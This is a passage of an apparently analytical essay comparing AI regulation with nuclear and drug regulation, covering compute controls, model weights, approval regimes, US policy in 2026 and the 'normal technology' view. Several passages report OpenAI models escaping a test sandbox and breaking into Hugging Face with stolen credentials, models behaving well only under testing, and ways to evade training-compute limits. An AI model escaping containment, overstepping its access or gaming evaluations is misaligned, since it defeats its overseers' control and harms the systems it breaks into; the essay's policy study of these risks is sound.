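- **Early development.** How scientists and governments dealt with nuclear technology when it was new, including attempts at secrecy.
- **International security.** Arms races, deterrence and the balance between rival powers.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Above all, whether AI needs a body like the IAEA, and how anyone could check that countries comply.
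- **Domestic safety regulation.** What AI regulators could learn from nuclear power and other high-risk industries.

Scholars in every group acknowledge large differences between the technologies. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison is still useful, because most of its uses don't require the technologies to be closely similar.

Some writers use the comparison with nuclear weapons to borrow ideas from nuclear strategy. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states don't try to dominate AI because rivals could sabotage their data centres.

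After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The Baruch Plan failed, but having it as a precedent makes it easier to discuss equally radical ideas for AI, such as international control of computing power.

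Hatz's method favours her conclusion to some extent, because someone who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but it doesn't test whether governments that rely on the analogy make better decisions.

Afina and Lewis think the nuclear analogy makes policy worse. In their view, it draws attention away from known harms and towards hypothetical ones, and it encourages governments to copy nuclear inspections, which can't work on software. If AI needs an international agency, they would model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence but doesn't carry out inspections. They also suggest building on the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises the world's radio rules.

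In *Today's AI Threat* (2024), published by CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They would instead compare it to nuclear winter, a disruption that would spread through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. Their examples of such disruption from AI are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, which already weaken trust and democratic debate.

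This is a good criticism of anyone who looks only for a sudden catastrophe. It is also an example of what Hatz describes, because Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack use a concept from nuclear research to explain how AI differs from a bomb. Afina and Lewis's objection is harder to answer in Hatz's terms. Discovering that an inspection system won't transfer to AI can teach scholars something, but a government that has already built one will have lost years. Whether such a system would transfer depends on what there is to inspect.

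### Cheap copying and private developers

The best argument that AI is the greater danger is that it could do very great harm, is cheap to copy and can be developed privately. This argument does not require an AI system to be more destructive than a bomb. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that AI resembles nuclear technology in that its consequences could be catastrophic and irreversible. But nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public, and treaties may be too slow to keep up.

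A calculation with invented numbers shows why copying matters. If each of nine states independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.9 per cent. If 10,000 people have a model capable of similar harm, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 per cent. Each person is a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe than each state, but the overall risk is about ten times as high.

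Private development may add to the danger because companies are under pressure to release products before their competitors. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which rivals are especially dangerous when closely matched. In that model, safety work can even increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Secrecy is not a reliable remedy either. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite its military security.

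The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that thousands of people could obtain a model that can do harm on a nuclear scale. Governments might prevent this by controlling the chips needed to build such a model or by restricting access to its weights.

### Chips as a counterpart to uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the nuclear and AI supply chains step by step. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models. In both cases, the stages are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. A chip is more like an enrichment centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing.

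Advanced chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear technology, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers agree to restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Inspectors track nuclear material from mine to reactor, and a register of chips could serve the same purpose.

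In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) see the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as one of the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. They propose chips that stop automatically after a set amount of computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available.

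Chips also have weaknesses as an object of control. They aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they can nuclear material. The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling, while a bomb's need for fissile material does not fall in the same way. Ansari describes several ways around a limit on training:

- A developer could train a large model in secret, use its answers to train a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. This is known as distillation.
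- A developer could split the work between cloud companies. BLOOM, an openly available language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which someone could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.
- Groups could train a model over the internet on machines in different countries. Start-ups have already done this with models of up to 10 billion parameters, though these are far smaller than frontier models.

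Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and found that those best suited to a treaty are mostly the least developed. Reliable meters inside chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, they would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to make such controls possible until between 2032 and 2036. If that period ends in 2032, the meters could arrive just in time or two years too late.

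Ansari thinks the meters can work even if they can be broken, as long as cheating is more expensive for a company than complying and a state that tampers with its chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find. The IAEA works in a similar way. It relies on the consent of member states and can't switch off anyone's reactor.

Afina and Lewis are right that inspectors cannot check software the way they check uranium, but their conclusion that nuclear methods have nothing to offer is too hasty. Training a frontier model still takes a large building full of specialised equipment from a few suppliers.

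### Model weights

Control over chips is much less useful once a model has been trained. Sastry and colleagues find no clear nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Information about bomb design has spread, but building a bomb still requires the material and a great deal of practical skill. Someone with moderate expertise can download model weights and run the finished model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

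The developer's safeguards offer little protection after that. Klyman and Piliero note that users can remove them cheaply with a little extra training, and that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download. The developer also can't make every user install a correction. A company that keeps its own weights secret may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability until someone else releases a similar model. The size of frontier models helps somewhat against theft, because copying terabytes of data is easier to notice than copying a short document.

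Even so, limits on chips can restrict some uses of a model after it has been downloaded, though they would hardly matter against a lone attacker who needed only one copy. An AI system that tried to take over by running hundreds of thousands of copies would still need a vast number of chips, and so would a company that used copies to automate its research. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, whereas a nuclear bomb can protect a city from a nuclear explosion only through the threat of retaliation.

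The evidence supports the claim that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. It does not yet support the claim that AI is more dangerous, because nobody has shown that a downloadable model lets one person kill as many people as a nuclear weapon could. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI gave novices no clear advantage in biology. If a later model gave them one, the comparison would change very quickly, because people could copy that model as easily as today's.

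Even if governments can't stop models from spreading, they can still agree on how to behave. Klyman and Piliero's examples include the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet warships kept their weapons but had to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could give similar warnings about AI incidents or large training runs. The United States also shared the technology behind permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Each side is safer if the other doesn't lose control, so rivals could share AI safety methods too.

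### What regulators require of a nuclear plant

The rules for nuclear power plants offer a model that doesn't depend on stopping the spread of a technology. The fourth group of works in Hatz's review, which covers domestic safety, is the most optimistic about borrowing from other industries.

An operator has to provide evidence that a nuclear plant is safe before running it. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose the same burden of proof for AI, which they call "affirmative safety". A developer would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires this proof, and AI has no counterpart to the numerical safety goals for reactors.

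Nuclear engineers also rely on defence in depth, using several barriers so that one failure does not release radiation. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency cooling and evacuation plans are there in case the barriers fail. AI companies have a rough equivalent in alignment training, filters, monitoring and isolated test environments.

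The AI version has a weakness that reactors lack, because a capable model can search for the weakest point in its barriers and steam in a containment building can't. Engineers can't treat the barriers as independent if the same model can look for ways through all of them. OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

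Incident reporting is the nuclear safety practice with the closest counterpart in AI. Nuclear operators and airlines report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them, and AI developers covered by California's law must report critical safety incidents to the state. Ortega, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, recommends deciding beforehand which events count. Otherwise a company has to judge whether its own failure was serious enough to report.

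Frontier AI has no equivalent of nuclear liability law. Many countries make a nuclear plant's operator responsible for damage from an accident, even if a supplier was at fault. In return, the law often caps what the operator must pay and has the government cover some of the remaining cost. It also often requires the operator to carry insurance. Victims know whom to claim from, and companies can insure against a risk that might otherwise bankrupt them.

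The cap also weakens the incentive to be careful. If an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and would do $100 billion of damage, its expected cost is $10 million a year. With a $10 billion cap, the operator bears only $1 million of that. Licences and inspections have to supply the rest of the incentive. Copying the cap for AI without the inspections would protect developers more than the public. Even without a cap, a company can't pay more than it owns. Sastry and colleagues give this as a reason to prevent the largest harms instead of relying on penalties afterwards.

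The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at reactors, and some people now want something similar at AI companies. In September 2026, more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the leading companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). According to *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026), Dario Amodei has asked for outside "embedded evaluators" at all of them. These evaluators would resemble reactor inspectors only if they had the power to make a company stop.

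### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious security incidents. The signatories want developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, accept independent oversight, and adopt strict standards immediately while governments work on formal rules.

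One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said the scientists wrote the letter because models had been breaking out of containment during tests. Riehl (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that they also want every security incident involving a containment failure reported to the regulator and eventually made public.

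Although the proposal is international, it is more like the rules for nuclear power than like weapons treaties. Its main tools are containment and incident reporting, and it would not allow some countries to have advanced AI while forbidding it to others. That may make it easier for rival countries to accept than the Baruch Plan was. But it would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

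Governments and companies prefer other approaches. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and the letter's signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models, which would go further than the letter.

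Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. His argument is a serious objection to treating the incidents as evidence that AI could cause extinction, but a weak objection to the letter's proposals. Three Mile Island was also an engineering failure, and regulators require containment and incident reports from nuclear plants because such failures happen.

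## The comparison with medicines

Nuclear engineers can predict much of what a reactor will do from its design. The human body is too complicated for anyone to do that with a new drug, so regulators judge medicines mainly by what happens when people take them. AI developers also learn what a model does mostly by running it, which is one reason people keep suggesting an approval process for AI like the one for drugs.

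### How a drug gets approved

Approval rules usually govern when a company may sell a product, but they can also cover its development, as *Certified Safe* (2024) notes. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how approval works for medicines. In the United States, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company tests the molecule in the laboratory and on animals. It must then register the drug with the FDA before giving it to people.
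2. In phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group, usually 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, to look for basic toxicity.
3. In phase II, up to a few hundred patients with the disease take it, so that researchers can look for signs that it works and find a suitable dose.
4. In phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the new drug or a comparison treatment, and researchers measure benefits and side effects.
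5. The company submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data. The FDA approves the drug, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
6. After approval, the FDA inspects factories and collects reports of side effects. It can order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

The company has to register the drug first, so the FDA learns about the trials at roughly the same time as the company does. This makes it harder to run several trials in private and submit only the best one. Most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

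The last step is the least reliable. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises. The FDA had less power over the companies because they already had permission to sell the drugs.

### The disasters behind the rules

The United States began with much weaker rules. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required honest labels and let officials act against a medicine only after it was on sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes the case of Clark Stanley, who sold snake-oil liniment. In 1916 government chemists found that the liniment was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

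In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting but poisonous solvent. The company did not test the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The "elixir sulfanilamide" killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the mixture contained alcohol. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a fixed time.

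That was still the law when an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back, at first because the safety data were thin and later because of reports that the drug damaged adults' nerves. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies, but officials at the time counted only 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. The 1962 amendments then required the FDA's explicit approval for each new drug and proof that it worked.

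Kelsey stopped thalidomide without having to show that it caused birth defects. The company had to show that the drug was safe, and its evidence wasn't good enough. If AI developers carried the same burden of proof, a regulator wouldn't need to explain exactly how a model could cause a disaster, which is what sceptics such as Gary Marcus ask of people who warn about extinction. It would only have to find the developer's evidence inadequate. But this rule also holds back safe products when the evidence is weak, and slow drug approval has itself caused deaths.

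### Hinton's proposal and Krishnan's refusal

Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval process for AI on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026. Shibu (2026) reported the proposal two days later in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, Hinton said that drug makers must convince the FDA before they can sell a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars. He thought AI companies should face at least that much. He also guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse.

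Hinton was not asking for AI to stop, and he compared good regulation to a steering wheel more than a brake. 虎嗅's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a longer Chinese account, explains that he had just attended a closed briefing for US senators, where the idea of treating AI like a drug had come up. He said AI systems could help with testing but should not be left to regulate one another, and that people should decide how much risk to accept.

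Three months earlier, the White House had ruled the idea out. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the *Financial Times* on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that he objected to companies needing "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" and thought a central regulator would slow progress.

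Critics of approval also worry that smaller companies could not afford it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing could become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents". A leading AI company could pay Hinton's billion dollars, but most start-ups could not. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to the largest models, as California's does, though start-ups that wanted to challenge the leaders would still have to pay.

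AEI would prefer standards that come from practitioners and improve with experience, which is a sensible way to deal with small, frequent failures. Medicine before 1938 also relied heavily on learning from experience, and that experience included the deaths caused by the elixir. The case for approval is therefore strongest for models whose first serious failure could be very large.

### How a model differs from a drug

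When a company seeks approval for a drug, it does so for a specific chemical composition, dose and disease. A general-purpose AI model has no good equivalent of any of these.

Because a drug has a defined use, researchers know which patients to recruit for trials and what counts as success. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but they are trained professionals and may have to answer for the decision in court. Anyone can give a frontier model a new task, including people who know nothing about its risks.

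For AI, the closest equivalent to a dose may be how long a model works without supervision and which systems it can reach. Both can be measured, but nobody has established how harm rises with either. Drug researchers can study this relationship by giving different doses to different groups and comparing the results.

Researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took a medicine because they all took the same molecule. The composition of an AI product is harder to define. Copies of a finished model can have identical weights, but small amounts of extra training can change how the model behaves, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the software around it can also alter its risk. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others.

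The FDA already faces a version of this problem, because it is applying medical device rules from 1976 to AI that learns and changes. KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026) discusses this issue.

The regulation of biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines, suggests a partial answer. Laboratory tests can often show that a biosimilar closely matches the original. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that trials in patients then add little, and that the FDA should demand evidence in proportion to the uncertainty that remains. An AI regulator could similarly ask for little evidence when a developer corrects a small fault and much more when a model gains the ability to find security flaws by itself. This would work only if the regulator could tell which changes were small, but even developers can be surprised by what a new model can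 do.

AI can also become dangerous earlier in its development than a drug does. A failed drug rarely harms anyone outside the trial, but an unreleased model can be dangerous if someone steals its weights, or if it escapes while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before a large training run. Drug companies need something similar before their first human trial, so AI regulation can still follow the medical pattern if it applies before the moment of sale.

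Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to approving AI like a drug. The first is enforcement, because a regulator has to know who is building and testing what. Insurers, pharmacies and doctors help to expose unapproved drugs. AI has no comparable network, although the companies that supply computing power can see large training runs. The second and perhaps more important obstacle is that researchers have no established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI, whereas they know how to look for liver damage from a drug and estimate its probability.

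Neither obstacle has to be permanent. Drug regulators also began without today's methods, and clinical trials and drug law developed together over most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, could produce the knowledge that an approval system needs. They concede that this gradual approach could fail if a disaster were so severe that people could not recover and apply the lesson.

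### What a clean test record proves

Even with a clear definition of failure, a regulator would need an enormous number of tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would make this result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n when n is large. This is the rule of three, which forecasters applied to nuclear war.

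If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take it, as many as 1,000 could still suffer liver failure. Regulators monitor drugs after approval partly because trials can't rule this out. They may well accept the risk for a drug that treats a deadly disease.

If an AI model has no failures in 3 million test conversations, the upper limit on its failure rate is about one in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion test conversations without a failure. If a person needed a minute to check each one, the checking would occupy 25,000 people for a year. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they would make mistakes of their own.

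How much 1,000 failures matter depends on what counts as a failure. Giving out working instructions for making a dangerous virus 1,000 times would be far more serious than giving 1,000 rude answers.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, someone trying to misuse a model keeps rephrasing requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random. Second, testers look for the dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

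Unlike a medicine, a model can also behave differently when tested, because it may detect signs of the test. Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training could encourage advanced models to behave well under testing and worse in use. According to 虎嗅, Hinton shares this worry and fears that rewarding a model for good behaviour may teach it to pass evaluations. Mythos 5 instead mistook real systems for a simulation. More tests of the same kind will not solve the problem if a model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies its setting as a test or real use.

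Aviation regulators set much stricter limits on failure rates than drug regulators do, and they rely on different evidence. Test flights alone can't show that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, because that would take 3 billion hours without one, so engineers analyse the parts and how they fit together. The worst AI failures need limits closer to aviation's than to medicine's, but developers understand their models about as poorly as pharmacologists understand a new molecule.

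In *When Code Isn't Law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue that inspectors can't check a deep-learning system against a specification, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than deliberate design. They propose licensing and containing today's opaque models, requiring developers to disclose information about training data, and supporting research into systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Mathematical proof of safety is the right standard for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but no frontier model comes with such a proof, so requiring one now would amount to a ban.

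### Whether competition lowers safety

Drug companies compete hard and would save a great deal of money by testing less. Carpenter and Ezell give two reasons why the need for approval stops them. First, the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests. Second, drug companies make more profit from their newest products than from older ones, partly because patents expire, so even a very successful company will soon need the regulator's approval again. A good reputation can make that approval quicker and more likely.

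An invented example shows why AI companies might test too little without such a rule. Two companies are about to launch rival models, each worth $10 billion to its maker. Thorough testing costs $1 billion. A company that skips it can launch early and take $4 billion of sales from a rival that tests. But each decision to skip testing also makes a scandal more likely, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion to each company. The table gives one company's profit.

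| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | $9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| **Company skips testing** | $12.5 billion | $7 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by skipping the tests. If both reason this way, each makes $7 billion, although each would have made $9 billion if both had tested. An approval rule solves the problem because neither company can sell an untested model. Drug makers still race to be first, but they have to complete trials before they can sell.

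It is harder to say how far real AI companies behave like this. They have the motive, and the AI Now Institute finds no equivalent in AI to drug makers' reason to comply. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups accused the companies of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. The letter is advocacy, and its accusations don't show that competition caused the alleged behavior.

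However, IT之家 reports that OpenAI held back a new model after testing because it was worried about whether the model would follow users' instructions and respect limits on its permissions. This is evidence that the company cares about more than launching first. But OpenAI set the standard itself and could decide when the model had met it, whereas a drug maker can do neither.

Hinton expects only some companies to be willing to slow down. He says large AI companies tend to support regulation until someone proposes a specific rule. Critics cite a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress as one example. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than an existing proposal. The size of the effect is hard to measure, because companies rarely announce which tests they decided not to run.

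Countries can also compete by lowering standards, though drug regulation offers some reassurance. European countries long accepted cheaper trials and less documentation than the United States did, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. AI may not follow the same course, because a country with weak drug rules mainly endangers its own patients, while a model developed under weak rules can do harm anywhere.

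### American practice in 2026

The United States has come closer to approving AI models than Krishnan's words suggest. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created such licensing without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

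Ten days later, the government intervened anyway. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The public lost access to the model for weeks, and it returned with new restrictions on what it would do. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. The company said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

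The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI confirmed those limits, concluded that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing system. Krishnan's promise, made a week later, was accurate in a narrow sense, because there was still no agency and no formal licence. But a company had good reason to find out whether the government would object before releasing a frontier model.

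The administration reportedly finished a framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner listed basic questions that remained open: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

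Secret vetting of AI models lacks much of what makes drug approval useful. A drug company knows which trials the FDA expects, so it has a reason to run them well. The Cato Institute complains of AI models that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release", and treats this as a reason to distrust government vetting. The problem is more the missing standards than the power to refuse release, since the FDA has that power and publishes detailed guidance on the evidence it wants.

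European and Californian law have the opposite gap. They require developers to assess or disclose risks but do not make them wait for permission. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation depends on combining mandatory tests with a veto, because the veto gives companies a reason to take the tests seriously.

The White House has also relied on voluntary promises. Under the accord that six companies signed in September, each must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. There is no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Further deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outside auditors may find problems that a company has missed, but they can't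 stop a release. The groups behind the September letter want Congress to require independent audits and to let the government, not the companies, set the standards.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

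| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main backers** | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests the models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main control** | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |

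The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, because a company would need permission to release an advanced model. Drug companies run or pay for their own trials and the FDA checks the results, while MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which deals with the danger from unreleased models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of their development. Drug law has nothing like this last power, since a new medicine doesn't help invent the next one.

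The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the bills. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, by which time the one or two years in Hinton's estimate might have passed. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

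## The view that AI is a normal technology

All three bills would control AI when a company builds or releases a model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should instead focus mostly on how people use AI and on what an attacker might target. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

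"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expects AI to matter as much. It rejects the picture of AI as a new species whose arrival would make past experience useless, and it says people can stay in control of AI without a scientific breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving quickly, so they don't count the quality of a new model as evidence for or against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they corrected readers who took GPT-5, a disappointing OpenAI model, as support for it. Hospitals or banks handing important decisions to AI within a year or two would weaken their case.

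### Four premises

The essay sets out a worldview more than a proof, but its argument has four main premises. A reader could accept some of them without the others.

| Premise | What follows from it | What survives if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities change society only after people build products, adopt them and reorganise around them, which takes decades | Economic change will be gradual, and institutions will have time to respond | People might still control AI, but jobs could disappear quickly |
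| Fields where mistakes are costly adopt AI especially slowly | Developers will find most dangerous faults in less important uses first | The wider economy could still change slowly, but regulators would have to hold back risky uses |
| Danger comes from power, and people can limit the power of even a very capable AI | People can avoid losing control without perfect alignment | Economic change could still be slow, and resilience would still help against ordinary misuse |
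| Defences near the likely target work better than limits on who may have AI | Governments should prefer resilience to restriction | The economic forecast stands, but the case for licences and chip controls grows |

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little and that a person can consistently accept one without the other. Evidence that offices are slow to adopt AI therefore does little to show that AI is safe.

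### From invention to diffusion

In the essay, invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation means turning those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work.

Electricity went through the same stages. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economist Paul David found that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners had tried to replace steam with electric power without changing anything else. The large gains came after they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged their factories around the assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

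Narayanan applied this history to programmers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work, and it is the only part that AI has sped up. If a project takes 30 days, with ten spent on code, making the coding ten times faster still leaves 21 days of work, and even instant coding would leave 20.

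That calculation assumes AI won't take over the other two thirds. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees this as the only real disagreement left. Theahura has not heard a reason why AI could not do any given human task, including managing other AIs. A company could pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings.

According to invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, AI companies already buy thousands of simulated workplaces designed by experts, such as a private equity deal with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Invertedpassion puts the industry that builds such training material at $10 billion. The 2025 essay described unwritten know-how as a barrier that developers would have to overcome sector by sector, perhaps firm by firm. Developers are now paying to overcome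 it, though models can learn from a simulated deal only what the expert thought to include.

Narayanan replies that AI remains much better at tasks where someone can check the result, and that some delays have nothing to do with intelligence. A new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of trials. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because those games carried no risk. Self-driving cars followed a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because it was too dangerous to let them learn by crashing.

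### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime or child mistreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is safety, since a complicated model is hard to test for every situation in which it will be used.

Their example of what can go wrong is a program from Epic, a seller of medical records software, that predicts sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* says that 170 hospitals and care providers installed the program from 2017 onwards. The FDA did not have to review it first. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency* reports that Epic claimed an accuracy of 76 to 83 per cent and paid some hospitals up to $1 million to adopt it.

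In 2021 independent researchers published a test of Epic's program for detecting sepsis. It scored 63 per cent on a measure where tossing a coin would score 50. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases and caught only 7 per cent of those that clinicians had missed. Epic had trained the program on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis from signs that a doctor suspected it.

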